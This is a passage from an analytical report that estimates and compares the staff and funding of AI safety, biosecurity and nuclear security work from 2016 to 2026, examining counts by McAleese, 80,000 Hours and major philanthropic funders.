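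Leech later wrote that the post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound, and defended estimating the absolute amount of indirect work even if it didn't change the ranking. Someone planning a career in AI safety needs to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is about to arrive. Leech did not think the estimate made AI safety a lower priority, partly because the field was still tiny compared with spending on capabilities. This is a weak reason, because the comparison is little help in judging the value of more safety work. Leech also gave a much better reason, that the field was small relative to the importance of the problem.

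### From 300 to 400 people

Two more estimates of the size of the field in 2022 followed Hilton's first. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) counted researchers organisation by organisation, using staff pages, publication lists, LinkedIn and questions to employees. It found 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded up to a total of 400. DeepMind and OpenAI had about 20 technical safety researchers each, and Anthropic had 15.

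Readers corrected the list in public. One argued that the non-technical total, then 93, should be about 55, because several of the policy institutes had few or no staff working on AI safety. McAleese removed two organisations and lowered the figures for others. Another reader noticed that McAleese had counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, as independent researchers when many worked for organisations already on the list. McAleese then looked up each author and found about 80 people who belonged to none of the listed organisations. They were still the largest entry in the table.

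McAleese also estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by 28% a year since 2000. This assumes that every organisation grew in a straight line from nothing at its founding to its size in 2022, so the growth rate mostly reflects when the surviving organisations began. The growth rate is therefore much weaker evidence than the headcount.

80,000 Hours raised its own estimate from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents in December 2022. Hilton (2023) explained in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that the new figure was meant to be a better estimate and did not show that the field had grown. The first figure had taken three or four hours' work and the new one about two days. Hilton combined three methods, including a version of Leech's model with stricter rules about which academic work was relevant.

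| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 151 | 347 |
| Leech's model, adapted | 580 | 100 | 680 |
| McAleese's list, adjusted | 267 | 81 | 348 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which gives about 310 technical staff and 110 others, and reported a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 for the total. Without the adapted version of Leech's model, the total would have been about 340. Most of the increase from 300 to 400 therefore came from counting some academic research that the first estimate had missed. The result agrees with McAleese's total of 400, but the two are not independent because McAleese's list was one of the three inputs.

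The new estimate still excluded people in supporting roles, such as operations staff. Hilton guessed there were about 800, with a range from 2 to more than 2,300. Including them would triple the headcount and lower the neglectedness score from 6.8 to 5.8. Spending totals normally include their salaries, so a headcount that leaves them out makes the field look more neglected than its budget does.

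Hilton did not think refining the estimate further would change anyone's decisions, because the field was highly neglected whether it had 300 people or 400. A reader replied that they could not tell from the profile whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. In 2025, McAleese suggested that the field would need at least a few thousand full-time workers, based on the resources similar problems had needed in the past.

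## Estimates of AI safety spending and staff since 2023

Since 2023, AI safety funding has grown much faster than the counted number of people working in the field. McAleese's counts rise from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million in 2024 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The counts miss some people, and the commitments include money that grantees will spend in later years.

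### McAleese's estimate for 2023

Stephen McAleese published *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in July 2023 as a guide for people looking for grants. It starts from three older estimates: Farquhar's for 2017, an 80,000 Hours figure of $40 million for what the effective altruism movement spent in 2019, and Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. McAleese then added up AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and other large funds, and estimated the funding from each remaining source. McAleese defined AI safety as research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones, and excluded work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

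| Source of money | 2023 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | Grants database |
| AI companies | $32 million | Model of team sizes and pay |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Published grants |
| Universities | $11 million | A $10 million US government programme plus a $1 million guess |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | About two thirds of its grants |
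| Individual donors | $2 million | Guesses |

McAleese gives no total, but these amounts come to about $125 million, which scores 5.8 for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale. Including two grant programmes of $10 million each would raise the total to $145 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced one in October 2023 and OpenAI announced the other in December, so hardly any of that money can have reached researchers that year.

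The post mentions £100 million that the UK government announced in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, but leaves it out of its closing summary of funding sources. At McAleese's exchange rate that is about $127 million, more than everything in the table. A new government team could not have spent it all in eight months, so adding the full amount to 2023 would overstate that year's spending, but some of it was certainly part of the field's funding.

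Grants are counted in the year the funder made them, so an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, counts entirely towards 2021 even though it was meant to last five years. Farquhar had counted money in the year the work happened, so the two series are not directly comparable.

The university figure is very uncertain, ranging in McAleese's model from $220,000 to $64 million a year depending on how much work by academics outside effective altruism counts. McAleese chose $1 million, before adding the government programme, because most university groups known for AI safety already get their money from funders in the table. Using $64 million instead would raise the 2023 total by half.

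McAleese updated the post in January 2025 with data on 2024 grants. Most amounts in the text are still for 2023, so that is the year to give when quoting them.

### The count of 1,100 people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most widely cited headcount. McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many full-time equivalents worked on AI safety. If an organisation also did other work, McAleese guessed the share that was relevant.

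The result was 604 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The first version of the analysis had 620 and 489, and listed one group, Apart Research, twice. Both totals round to 1,100.

Eleven organisations have at least 25 people each and together account for about 410 of the total. The UK AI Security Institute has the most, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff, followed by the European AI Office with 50. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI have 40 each. OpenAI has 25, of whom 15 are technical. About 40% of the technical staff work at organisations founded since 2023.

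For 2022, McAleese gives 300 technical and 100 other staff, the same total as in the original count that year. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* instead uses the organisation's first 2022 estimate of 300 people in all, which makes the field look 3.7 times as large as it was three years earlier. With McAleese's 2022 total, the ratio is 2.75. The smaller ratio is better to quote because 80,000 Hours had raised its own 2022 estimate to 400 by the end of that year.

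Even McAleese's two counts cover slightly different groups. The 2022 list included about 80 independent researchers, but the 2025 list includes only a couple of individuals by name. Without independents, technical staff roughly tripled, from about 200 to 600, rather than doubling.

The non-technical figures probably overstate growth. In the published table, about 290 of the 489 non-technical staff work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted fewer than 100 people in the whole category. Some of those organisations have grown, but the new list also seems to include more general work on AI policy and ethics. For example, it lists 15 people at each of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study the effects of AI on society in general.

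McAleese gives separate evidence that AI governance has grown. The number of researchers on Google Scholar who described their field as AI governance rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so a change in fashion could explain part of the increase.

An exponential curve fitted to the data on technical staff since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. The curve from the 2022 post predicted 484 technical staff by 2025, about 20% below the new count. McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical data and reported growth of about 30% a year. That figure can only be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year and its percentage growth therefore falls over time.

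### What the count leaves out

A researcher at CHAI objected that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations, who are fewer than the people working on AI safety, because many academics do such work without calling it that or belonging to a listed group. The researcher also said the count omitted Chinese research groups and estimated that CHAI had 18 technical staff, not 10. McAleese agreed that the count was a proxy for the size of the field, but the revised table still lists 10 technical staff at CHAI.

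Company staff are another gap. The list has no non-technical staff at Anthropic and nobody at all from xAI, the developer of Grok.

Some entries are too high. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the staff at these two institutes would remove about 30 people, or 3% of the total. McAleese probably left out more people than that, as the commenter from CHAI also thought.

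### Why 80,000 Hours says both 1,000 and "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours uses McAleese's count in several places but gives different figures for the size of the field. In its careers guide, it estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says 1,100 may be an undercount, because that figure covers only organisations that "explicitly brand themselves" as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks.

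| Published figure | Whom it covers | Score for staff |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | Technical staff at organisations on McAleese's list | 6.4 |
| About 1,000 | People researching alignment and control, according to the careers guide | 6.0 |
| 1,100 | Everyone on McAleese's list | 5.9 |
| A few thousand | People focused on major risks from advanced AI, at any organisation | 5.0, if 3,000 |

These pages define the field differently, and none reports a new count. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours supports its figure of 1,000 with McAleese's figures of 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. That reading is generous, because the 500 include campaigners and officials, and the technical list covers subjects such as AI forecasting and security. Counting only alignment and control researchers at the listed organisations would give fewer than 600.

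The larger estimate covers more risks as well as more employers. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the few thousand people focus on risks other than AI systems that might seek power, such as misuse or the possibility that a small group could use AI to take control of a country. It does not explain how it reached "a few thousand".

Errors in the staff numbers at listed organisations are unlikely to explain the gap. If McAleese had undercounted every technical group as badly as he did CHAI, the technical total would be nearly 1,100 and the whole field about 1,600. To reach 3,000, another 1,400 people would have to work at unlisted organisations. That is plausible now that the field includes people in universities, companies and governments, but nobody has published a list of these organisations.

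In a reply to a reader, Todd was "pretty confident" that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people work on misalignment (AI systems having aims their developers did not intend). Todd based this on knowing the organisations involved. The guide's figure for what looks like the same problem is lower, at 1,000, possibly because it covers only researchers and Todd meant everyone working on misalignment. Todd also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster with a strong record, but these were unpublished.

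Narrower problems look far more neglected. According to 80,000 Hours, only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. If 50 people worked on it, the problem would score 8.6 for neglectedness, close to the rating 80,000 Hours gave AI safety as a whole in 2017.

McAleese counts 79 staff at advocacy groups, or 7% of the field's total. Michael Dickens, in a report surveying the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that funders neglect the work of persuading governments to adopt safety measures. According to the report's summary, this work receives less than a tenth as much funding as research, but the figure is based on quick estimates, and Dickens did not seriously try to measure the difference. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every advocate.

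### Philanthropic funding in 2025 and 2026

Funders' announcements give a better picture of recent giving than any estimate of the whole field. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The $168 million is more than three times McAleese's figure of $46 million for 2023, although a broader definition may explain part of the increase.

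The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide to donors, has the most complete list of other funders. Its author compiled the numbers from public statements and warns that many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Expected commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
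| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess at a share of a $1 billion pledge |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of a planned $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Five smaller funders | About $20 million | About $40 million | Plans and past giving |

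The rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of the Bulletin's $400 million would lower the 2025 total to about $500 million. The Bulletin got its figure by adding up public grants in two of Coefficient's funds, which probably cover a somewhat different set of projects.

The total for 2026 is much less reliable because a third of it comes from two extrapolations. Longview's website listed $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled the increase to estimate giving for the full year, but one or two large donations could account for most of that increase. Longview also works on other catastrophic risks. Its account of 2025 describes more than $50 million across all the risks it works on, including nuclear projects, so the $60 million in the table is probably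 too high for AI safety alone.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the clearest case of a new donor whose wealth comes from AI company shares. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises at least $1 billion "over the next year", which may run into 2027, for medical research, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and other programmes. The Bulletin counts $250 million of this as AI safety, which is what AI resilience would get if the foundation split the money equally among four areas.

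Even that would overstate AI safety's share, because AI resilience also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Another equal split would leave about $60 million for the safety of AI models. The label can also be misleading. The foundation's first big AI programme gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, which has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

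Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give $100 million in 2026, but that total may include its grants for animal welfare and for improving democracy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving has barely changed since 2023, when McAleese estimated it at $30 million. The fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, gave $10 million to 27 projects through a programme for academic AI safety research. Much of the foundation's wider AI funding is meant to speed up AI progress.

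More money may come from people who have become rich through AI companies. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy. Berger also reports that in 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than its main backer, across all its causes, from global health to farm animals. Coefficient Giving is helping organisations grow now, partly so that they can use such donations later, though it says the size and timing of the donations are unclear. Neither publication includes an estimate of how much will go to AI safety.

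### From commitments to spending

A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient Giving has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Together these grants add $138 million to its 2026 commitments but only about $58 million to its annual spending. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will need time to hire people before it can spend most of the money.

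We can estimate spending by spreading each year's commitments evenly over the length of the grants. If Coefficient's average grant lasts two years, its grantees would spend about $675 million in 2026, from commitments made in 2025 and 2026. If it lasts three years, they would spend about $505 million, including money committed in 2024. Both figures are probably too high, because much of the money was committed in August or later. The other funders gave about $150 million in 2025. If they give the same amount in 2026, philanthropic spending will be somewhere between $500 million and $800 million, well below the $1.8 billion in expected giving.

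Promised money can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund made about $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August 2022, according to McAleese. After FTX went bankrupt, many recipients of later donations had to return them. Coefficient's commitments are much safer, but a donor whose wealth depends on AI shares could be unable to give everything it promised if those shares lost value.

Estimates of AI safety spending can easily count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes $30 million from five supporters, including a company-backed fund. At least three of the five also appear in lists of funders, so adding FAR.AI's income to those funders' giving would count much of it twice. Including smaller funds can also cause double-counting, because they pass on money from larger ones. But the five smallest funders account for only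 about 2% of the Bulletin's total for 2026, so overlaps among them make little difference.

FAR.AI's announcement also allows a rare check on McAleese's 2025 headcount. Both put FAR.AI at 15 researchers, but the group plans to have more than 30 within a year, so the listed figure will soon be out of date.

Spending per person is also rising. McAleese lists 10 staff at Redwood, and its new grant is worth at least $35 million a year. At the $100,000 per worker in the 80,000 Hours scoring table, that would pay for 350 people, but Redwood is unlikely to hire nearly that many. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for the best researchers. Headcount is therefore becoming a less accurate measure of the field's resources.

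### Government funding

Governments barely featured in estimates of the field before 2023. They now employ about 135 of the people on McAleese's list: 75 at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Headcounts are a poor guide to what these bodies cost. At $100,000 each, the 135 staff would cost $13.5 million a year, but the UK alone had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. Testing advanced AI requires expensive computing and specialists who could earn far more in industry, and the institute also funds outside research. The announcement did not say how the £100 million would be divided between years, so it does not provide a reliable annual budget.

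Other countries are even harder to include. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* compares the institutes that governments have set up, but leaves out Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea, which had joined the network but announced few details of their plans. A total based only on published budgets will miss some government work and may count plans that are never carried out.

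It can be unclear how much of a research grant to count as AI safety spending. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over 2023 and 2024 for research on making machine learning safe, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the whole programme to philanthropic giving would count that $5 million twice. In 2022 a UK funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students. McAleese did not count this money as safety funding, because "responsible and trustworthy" AI was only one of many subjects, alongside health, farming and defence.

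### What AI companies spend

McAleese's $32 million for companies is an estimate of what their safety teams would cost if the teams were nonprofits. McAleese guessed the size of each team, multiplied it by typical pay, and doubled the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The model's range is $19 million to $54 million a year.

| Company | Safety team in 2023 | Typical salary | Cost per person | Annual cost of the team |
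|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The cost per person for Anthropic appears to be an error, since doubling its salary figure gives $720,000. The choice of multiplier affects the estimate more. McAleese chose about two based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, which showed total expenses of 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood. Using Redwood's ratio for the companies would raise the estimate from $32 million to $53 million. McAleese thought the original figure was probably too low because a company like OpenAI would spend much more on computing than Redwood does.

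Replacing the guessed team sizes with the 2025 headcounts gives a slightly higher result. Anthropic's 40 technical staff, DeepMind's 30, OpenAI's 15 and Conjecture's 10 would cost about $48 million a year at the 2023 rates, or about $79 million with Redwood's ratio. Neither figure includes pay rises since 2023, and both depend on headcounts that McAleese estimated from outside the companies.

Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of this calculation: what safety researchers earn in salary and shares, how many other employees work on safety part of the time, and how much computing the companies set aside for safety experiments. Computing is the largest unknown, because a small team that can run experiments on a company's best models may cost more in computing than in wages.

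Even with access to the accounts, an analyst would have to decide which work to count. McAleese credits OpenAI with contributing to safety by inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique also helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use. Counting all such training would greatly increase the total, but excluding it would omit some of the field's most influential research. The analyst would also have to decide whether to count companies' spending on policy. Dickens argues that most of it does harm because companies mainly lobby against safety rules.

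Investment in AI companies is a much worse measure. By the time of McAleese's estimate, Anthropic had raised over $7 billion, more than 50 times the whole field's 2023 total of $125 million. Almost all of that capital was for building and selling AI. Conjecture, a much smaller company, had raised $25 million, several times the likely annual cost of its safety team. Investors also back start-ups that sell security tools for AI systems. These companies may do useful safety research, but their funding also pays for sales staff and ordinary product development.

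### How large the total could be

The careers guide puts spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours describes this as an upper estimate meant to show only the order of magnitude, and says it counted only government and grant funding. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone should exceed $1 billion in 2026, but actual spending by foundations is probably still below that, so the guide's figure remains reasonable for a single year.

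With $500 million to $800 million in philanthropic spending, AI safety would score 4.6 to 4.2 for neglectedness, down from 5.8 on McAleese's figures for 2023. Adding government institutes and the $48 million to $79 million for company teams would lower the score only slightly. On these figures, AI safety is no longer the tiny field it was in 2017, which changes how its neglectedness compares with that of biosecurity and nuclear security.

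Company spending could change the result far more. 80,000 Hours says investors and companies put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into making AI more powerful. If the total were $200 billion and companies spent 1% of it on safety, that would be $2 billion, about 25 times the highest estimate based on team sizes. AI safety's score would then fall to about 3. The $200 billion and the 1% are both assumptions, but outsiders have no good way to rule out spending on that scale.

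## How the ranking of the three fields changed from 2016 to 2026

Around 2016, AI safety had the least money of the three fields on every measure with published figures. By 2026 it still had the least in total, but the gap in quality-adjusted spending had shrunk from a factor of at least 150 to less than two. Private donors, who had given AI safety much less than nuclear security, were now giving it more than ten times as much.

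The table below shows the figures side by side. Brackets mark figures that are for a different year, cover only part of a field or come from a calculation. A blank cell means there is no published figure.

| Year | Field | Gross spending | Quality-adjusted spending | Philanthropic spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI safety | $6.6 million (direct work only) | | | Under 100 (2017) |
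| 2016 | Biosecurity | | | | |
| 2016 | Nuclear security | $10 billion or more | $1–10 billion | $30 million (2015) or $46 million | |
| 2020 | AI safety | $50 million (direct work only) | | $40 million (2019, effective altruism donors) | |
| 2020 | Biosecurity | $3.2 billion or $17 billion (US only, 2019) | $1 billion | | |
| 2020 | Nuclear security | | | $34 million, or $47 million (average for 2014–2020) | |
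| 2022 | AI safety | $125 million (2023, direct work only) | | $82 million (2023) | 400 |
| 2022 | Biosecurity | $24.3 billion (US only, 2023) | | | |
| 2022 | Nuclear security | | | $27 million (2021) | |
| 2024 | AI safety | | | $168 million (one funder's commitments) | |
| 2024 | Biosecurity | $130 billion | | $1 billion, including $40 million for the worst pandemics | |
| 2024 | Nuclear security | $10 billion | $1 billion | $30–35 million | 20,000 (calculated from spending) |
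| 2026 | AI safety | $1 billion (alignment and control, upper estimate) | | $500–800 million (calculated from commitments) | 1,100 (2025) or a few thousand |
| 2026 | Biosecurity | $27 billion (US only) | | Over $150 million (one funder, part of the year) | |
| 2026 | Nuclear security | | | $5.4 million (one group's first grants) | |

The nuclear totals of $46 million, $34 million and $27 million come from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from about 2022. It quotes the Peace and Security Funding Map, probably the same database that Toma used. The map's average for 2016 to 2020 is $57 million, higher than Toma's $47 million, perhaps because Toma left out government donors and included two earlier years.

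The latest nuclear figure covers only one new source of money, a group of funders called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the group gave $5.44 million to 12 projects in January 2026, chosen from nearly 500 applications. If none of this replaces older grants, it adds about 17% to the $32 million a year that remained after the MacArthur Foundation left the field.

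Biosecurity has no entry for 2016 because the nearest estimate, $6 billion, covers only US federal spending in 2012. Biosecurity also has no headcount for any year, so nobody can rank all three fields by number of staff.

The estimates for AI safety include only work meant to prevent a catastrophe and count that work in full, so the field has no quality-adjusted figures. The comparisons below use its undiscounted total, which makes AI safety look somewhat better funded than it would if its weaker grants were discounted too.

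### The order by total spending

By gross spending, AI safety has always been the most neglected of the three fields. In 2016 the world spent about 1,500 times as much on preventing nuclear war as on AI safety. Nuclear security's $10 billion is still ten times as much if AI safety now receives $1 billion, the upper estimate in the 80,000 Hours careers guide. Biosecurity is the least neglected by a wide margin, whether the world spends the published $130 billion on it or the roughly $80 billion that remains after correcting the contractor's budget error.

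The gap is much smaller on quality-adjusted totals.

| Year | AI safety | Compared with | How many times AI safety's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Nuclear security, $1–10 billion | 150–1,500 |
| 2020 | $50 million | Biosecurity, $1 billion | 20 |
| 2023 | $125 million | Biosecurity or nuclear security, $1 billion each | 8 |
| 2026 | $550–880 million | Biosecurity or nuclear security, $1 billion each | 1.1–1.8 |

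The 2026 figure for AI safety combines the $500–800 million in philanthropic spending with $48–79 million for company safety teams. It excludes government institutes, whose annual budgets are unclear. On the 80,000 Hours scale, AI safety's advantage in neglectedness fell from at least 4.4 points in 2016 to 2.6 in 2020 and at most 0.5 in 2026. If the other two factors were equal, 80,000 Hours would have been reasonably confident in the 2016 difference but would already have considered the 2020 difference close.

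Almost all of this change comes from the growth of AI safety. The biosecurity figure has stayed at $1 billion since 2020 only because nobody has revised it. If quality-adjusted biosecurity spending had grown by 59%, as US biodefence spending did, it would now be about $1.6 billion, or 1.8 to 2.9 times as much as AI safety spending.

The ranking of biosecurity relative to nuclear security also changed, because 80,000 Hours revised its estimate of nuclear security funding, not because either field gained or lost money. The old estimate was $1–10 billion. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about $3 billion, which made biosecurity look three times as neglected as nuclear security. In 2024, 80,000 Hours cut the nuclear estimate to $1 billion, and the two fields tied.

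These totals still overstate how neglected AI safety is relative to biosecurity, because Lewis's $1 billion for biosecurity includes indirect effort and the AI safety figures do not. If only direct effort is counted, biosecurity falls below $500 million and is slightly more neglected than AI safety. Direct biosecurity spending has probably grown since Lewis wrote in 2020, so the two may now be about equally neglected.

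Staff numbers make AI safety look much more neglected than money does, but they exaggerate its gap with nuclear security because only the AI safety figures are real headcounts. The figure of 20,000 nuclear security workers comes from dividing the field's $1 billion by a $50,000 salary. It is 7 times the higher count of AI safety workers (3,000) and 18 times the lower one (1,100). Dividing AI safety's $550–880 million by the same salary would give it 11,000 to 18,000 workers, several times the number anyone has counted.

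### When AI safety overtook nuclear security in philanthropy

AI safety probably overtook nuclear security in private funding in 2020 or 2021. The table gives both series in millions of dollars.

| Year | Nuclear security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 46 | About 5 |
| 2017 | 73 | About 7 |
| 2018 | 84 | |
| 2019 | 50 | 40 |
| 2020 | 34 | 10–50 |
| 2021 | 27 | At least 31 |
| 2022 | | At least 32 |
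| 2023 | | 82 |

The AI safety figures for 2016 and 2017 are Farquhar's totals, excluding the companies' own research. The later figures come from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which collects older estimates and grants data. The 2022 figure covers only the FTX Future Fund's grants up to August.

Nuclear security was still slightly ahead in 2019. The ranking for 2020 depends on where AI safety spending fell within Ord's range of $10–50 million. Hilton later estimated it at $50 million, the top of that range, which would put AI safety ahead.

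In 2021, three gifts to AI safety groups added up to more than the funding map's total for nuclear security. An anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it another $4 million. Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Both 2021 totals are incomplete. The nuclear total of $27 million looks too low, because MacArthur's final round of grants alone was worth about $30 million, although some of those grants may belong to other years. The AI total of $31 million includes the $11 million grant, which was meant to last five years. But it leaves out the year's other AI safety grants and a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, which McAleese also leaves out of the overview's chart. The institute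 also works on nuclear war and pandemics, but if only 5% of the donation went to AI safety, the 2021 AI total would double.

By 2023, nuclear security clearly received less philanthropic funding than AI safety. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* puts nuclear philanthropy at about $30 million a year after MacArthur's withdrawal. Adding the roughly $10 million a year that MacArthur was still paying out gives $40 million, and Toma expected $42 million, counting new funders. Both totals are about half of AI safety's $82 million.

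The difference has since grown much larger. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, more than the $336 million McAleese had counted for all its AI safety grants since 2017. If nuclear philanthropy is still $30–40 million, AI safety now receives 12 to 27 times as much. Excluding weak AI safety grants is unlikely to reverse that order, because a reversal would require less than a twelfth of the AI safety money to be well targeted.

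Philanthropic funding for work on the worst pandemics also overtook funding for nuclear security, but later. The two were nearly level in 2024, at about $40 million for the worst pandemics and $30–35 million for nuclear security. Coefficient Giving raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its 2024 total matches the contractor's survey, which had estimated Coefficient's biosecurity giving at $30 million a year.

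Coefficient's funding for AI safety has grown at a similar rate to its biosecurity funding. Its AI safety commitments were 5.6 times its biosecurity grants in 2024 and 5.4 times in 2025, and the ratio will probably be close to that in 2026. AI safety's position relative to catastrophic biosecurity has therefore hardly changed since 2024, at least at their largest shared funder, while nuclear security has fallen far behind both.

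If biosecurity includes all $1 billion that foundations gave to outbreak prevention in 2024, AI safety instead ranks between nuclear security and biosecurity on estimated spending. If you count promises in full, AI safety's expected $1.8 billion for 2026 exceeds even this broad biosecurity total.

### Two judgements from 2024

Two statements from 2024 seem to disagree about whether nuclear security is more neglected than AI safety. In its nuclear profile, 80,000 Hours judged the risk of a large nuclear catastrophe "probably less neglected than reducing risks from AI". Benjamin Todd, one of its co-founders, argued that nuclear security was even more neglected than AI safety.

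80,000 Hours and Todd used different measures. 80,000 Hours judged the field as a whole, including about $1 billion in quality-adjusted government spending. Todd compared philanthropy, and limited the claim to "at least on this dimension". Donors gave nuclear security about $30 million a year after MacArthur left, while Todd put AI safety, catastrophic biological risks and factory farming in the hundreds of millions. Todd accepted that a full comparison should include government money, and thought nuclear security was then about as neglected as biosecurity.

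80,000 Hours also agreed with Todd about philanthropy. Its profile says that donors gave less to nuclear security than to its other top problems, and cites a figure of "at least $50 million" for AI. That appears to be Hilton's estimate for 2020, which was badly out of date by 2024. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, so private funding for AI safety was at least five times that for nuclear security, rather than the roughly one and a half times implied by the $50 million figure.

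Todd's comparison with biosecurity is less well supported. The survey's estimate of $40 million for the worst pandemics in 2024 is far below hundreds of millions, and only slightly above the nuclear total. Todd may have been counting several years of grants or using a broader definition. His claim was much closer to true by 2026, when Coefficient's biosecurity grants exceeded $150 million.

Comparing only philanthropy gives the opposite result from comparing total spending because governments pay for most nuclear security work, while donors account for most of the known spending on AI safety. Philanthropy is about 3% of quality-adjusted nuclear security spending and about 90% of the 2026 total for AI safety. The AI safety share would be much lower if companies spend far more on safety than estimates based on their team sizes suggest.

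### Why the current 80,000 Hours profiles give no direct ranking

80,000 Hours now uses a different measure for each of the three fields. Its AI profile counts people, its pandemics profile opens with gross spending, and its nuclear profile gives quality-adjusted spending.

| Profile | Main figure | Equivalent neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A few thousand people | 5.0, if 3,000 |
| Pandemics | $130 billion, gross | 0 |
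| Nuclear weapons | $1 billion, quality-adjusted | 4.0 |

These figures differ by a factor of 130 because the nuclear security figure is discounted and the pandemic prevention figure is not. Lewis's quality-adjusted estimate for pandemics is $1 billion, the same as the nuclear figure. Gross spending is $10 billion for nuclear security and $130 billion for pandemics, which makes nuclear security 13 times as neglected.

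The AI profile is the hardest to compare with the others because it no longer gives a spending total. Instead, 80,000 Hours compares the field's few thousand workers with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Its overview of AI risks adds that the World Health Organization employs more than 8,000 people. These comparisons show that AI safety is small next to conservation or public health, but they don't help a reader choose between AI safety and nuclear security.

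In its pandemics profile, 80,000 Hours says that interest in AI safety began to grow rapidly in 2023, but still considers the field more neglected than biosecurity. This is true of gross spending, but not of philanthropy aimed at the worst pandemics. It is probably also true of quality-adjusted spending, though by a much smaller margin than in 2023.

### How far the order depends on the discounts

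The table tests the quality-adjusted ranking by changing one assumption at a time. The base case uses $650 million for AI safety, which is the middle of the range for philanthropic spending in 2026, and $1 billion each for biosecurity and nuclear security. The other rows either count a different share of gross spending ($10 billion for nuclear security and $130 billion for biosecurity) or add company spending to AI safety.

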